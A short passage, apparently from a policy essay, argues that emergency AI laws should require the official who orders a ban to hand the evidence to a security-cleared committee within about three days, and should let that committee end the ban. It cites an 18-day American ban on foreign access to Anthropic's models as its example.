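Even 21 days may be too long to wait for any check. The American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so the South African rule would not have forced a vote on it. An emergency law for AI should therefore require the official who orders a ban to give the evidence to a committee with security clearance within, say, three days, and should let the committee end the ban.
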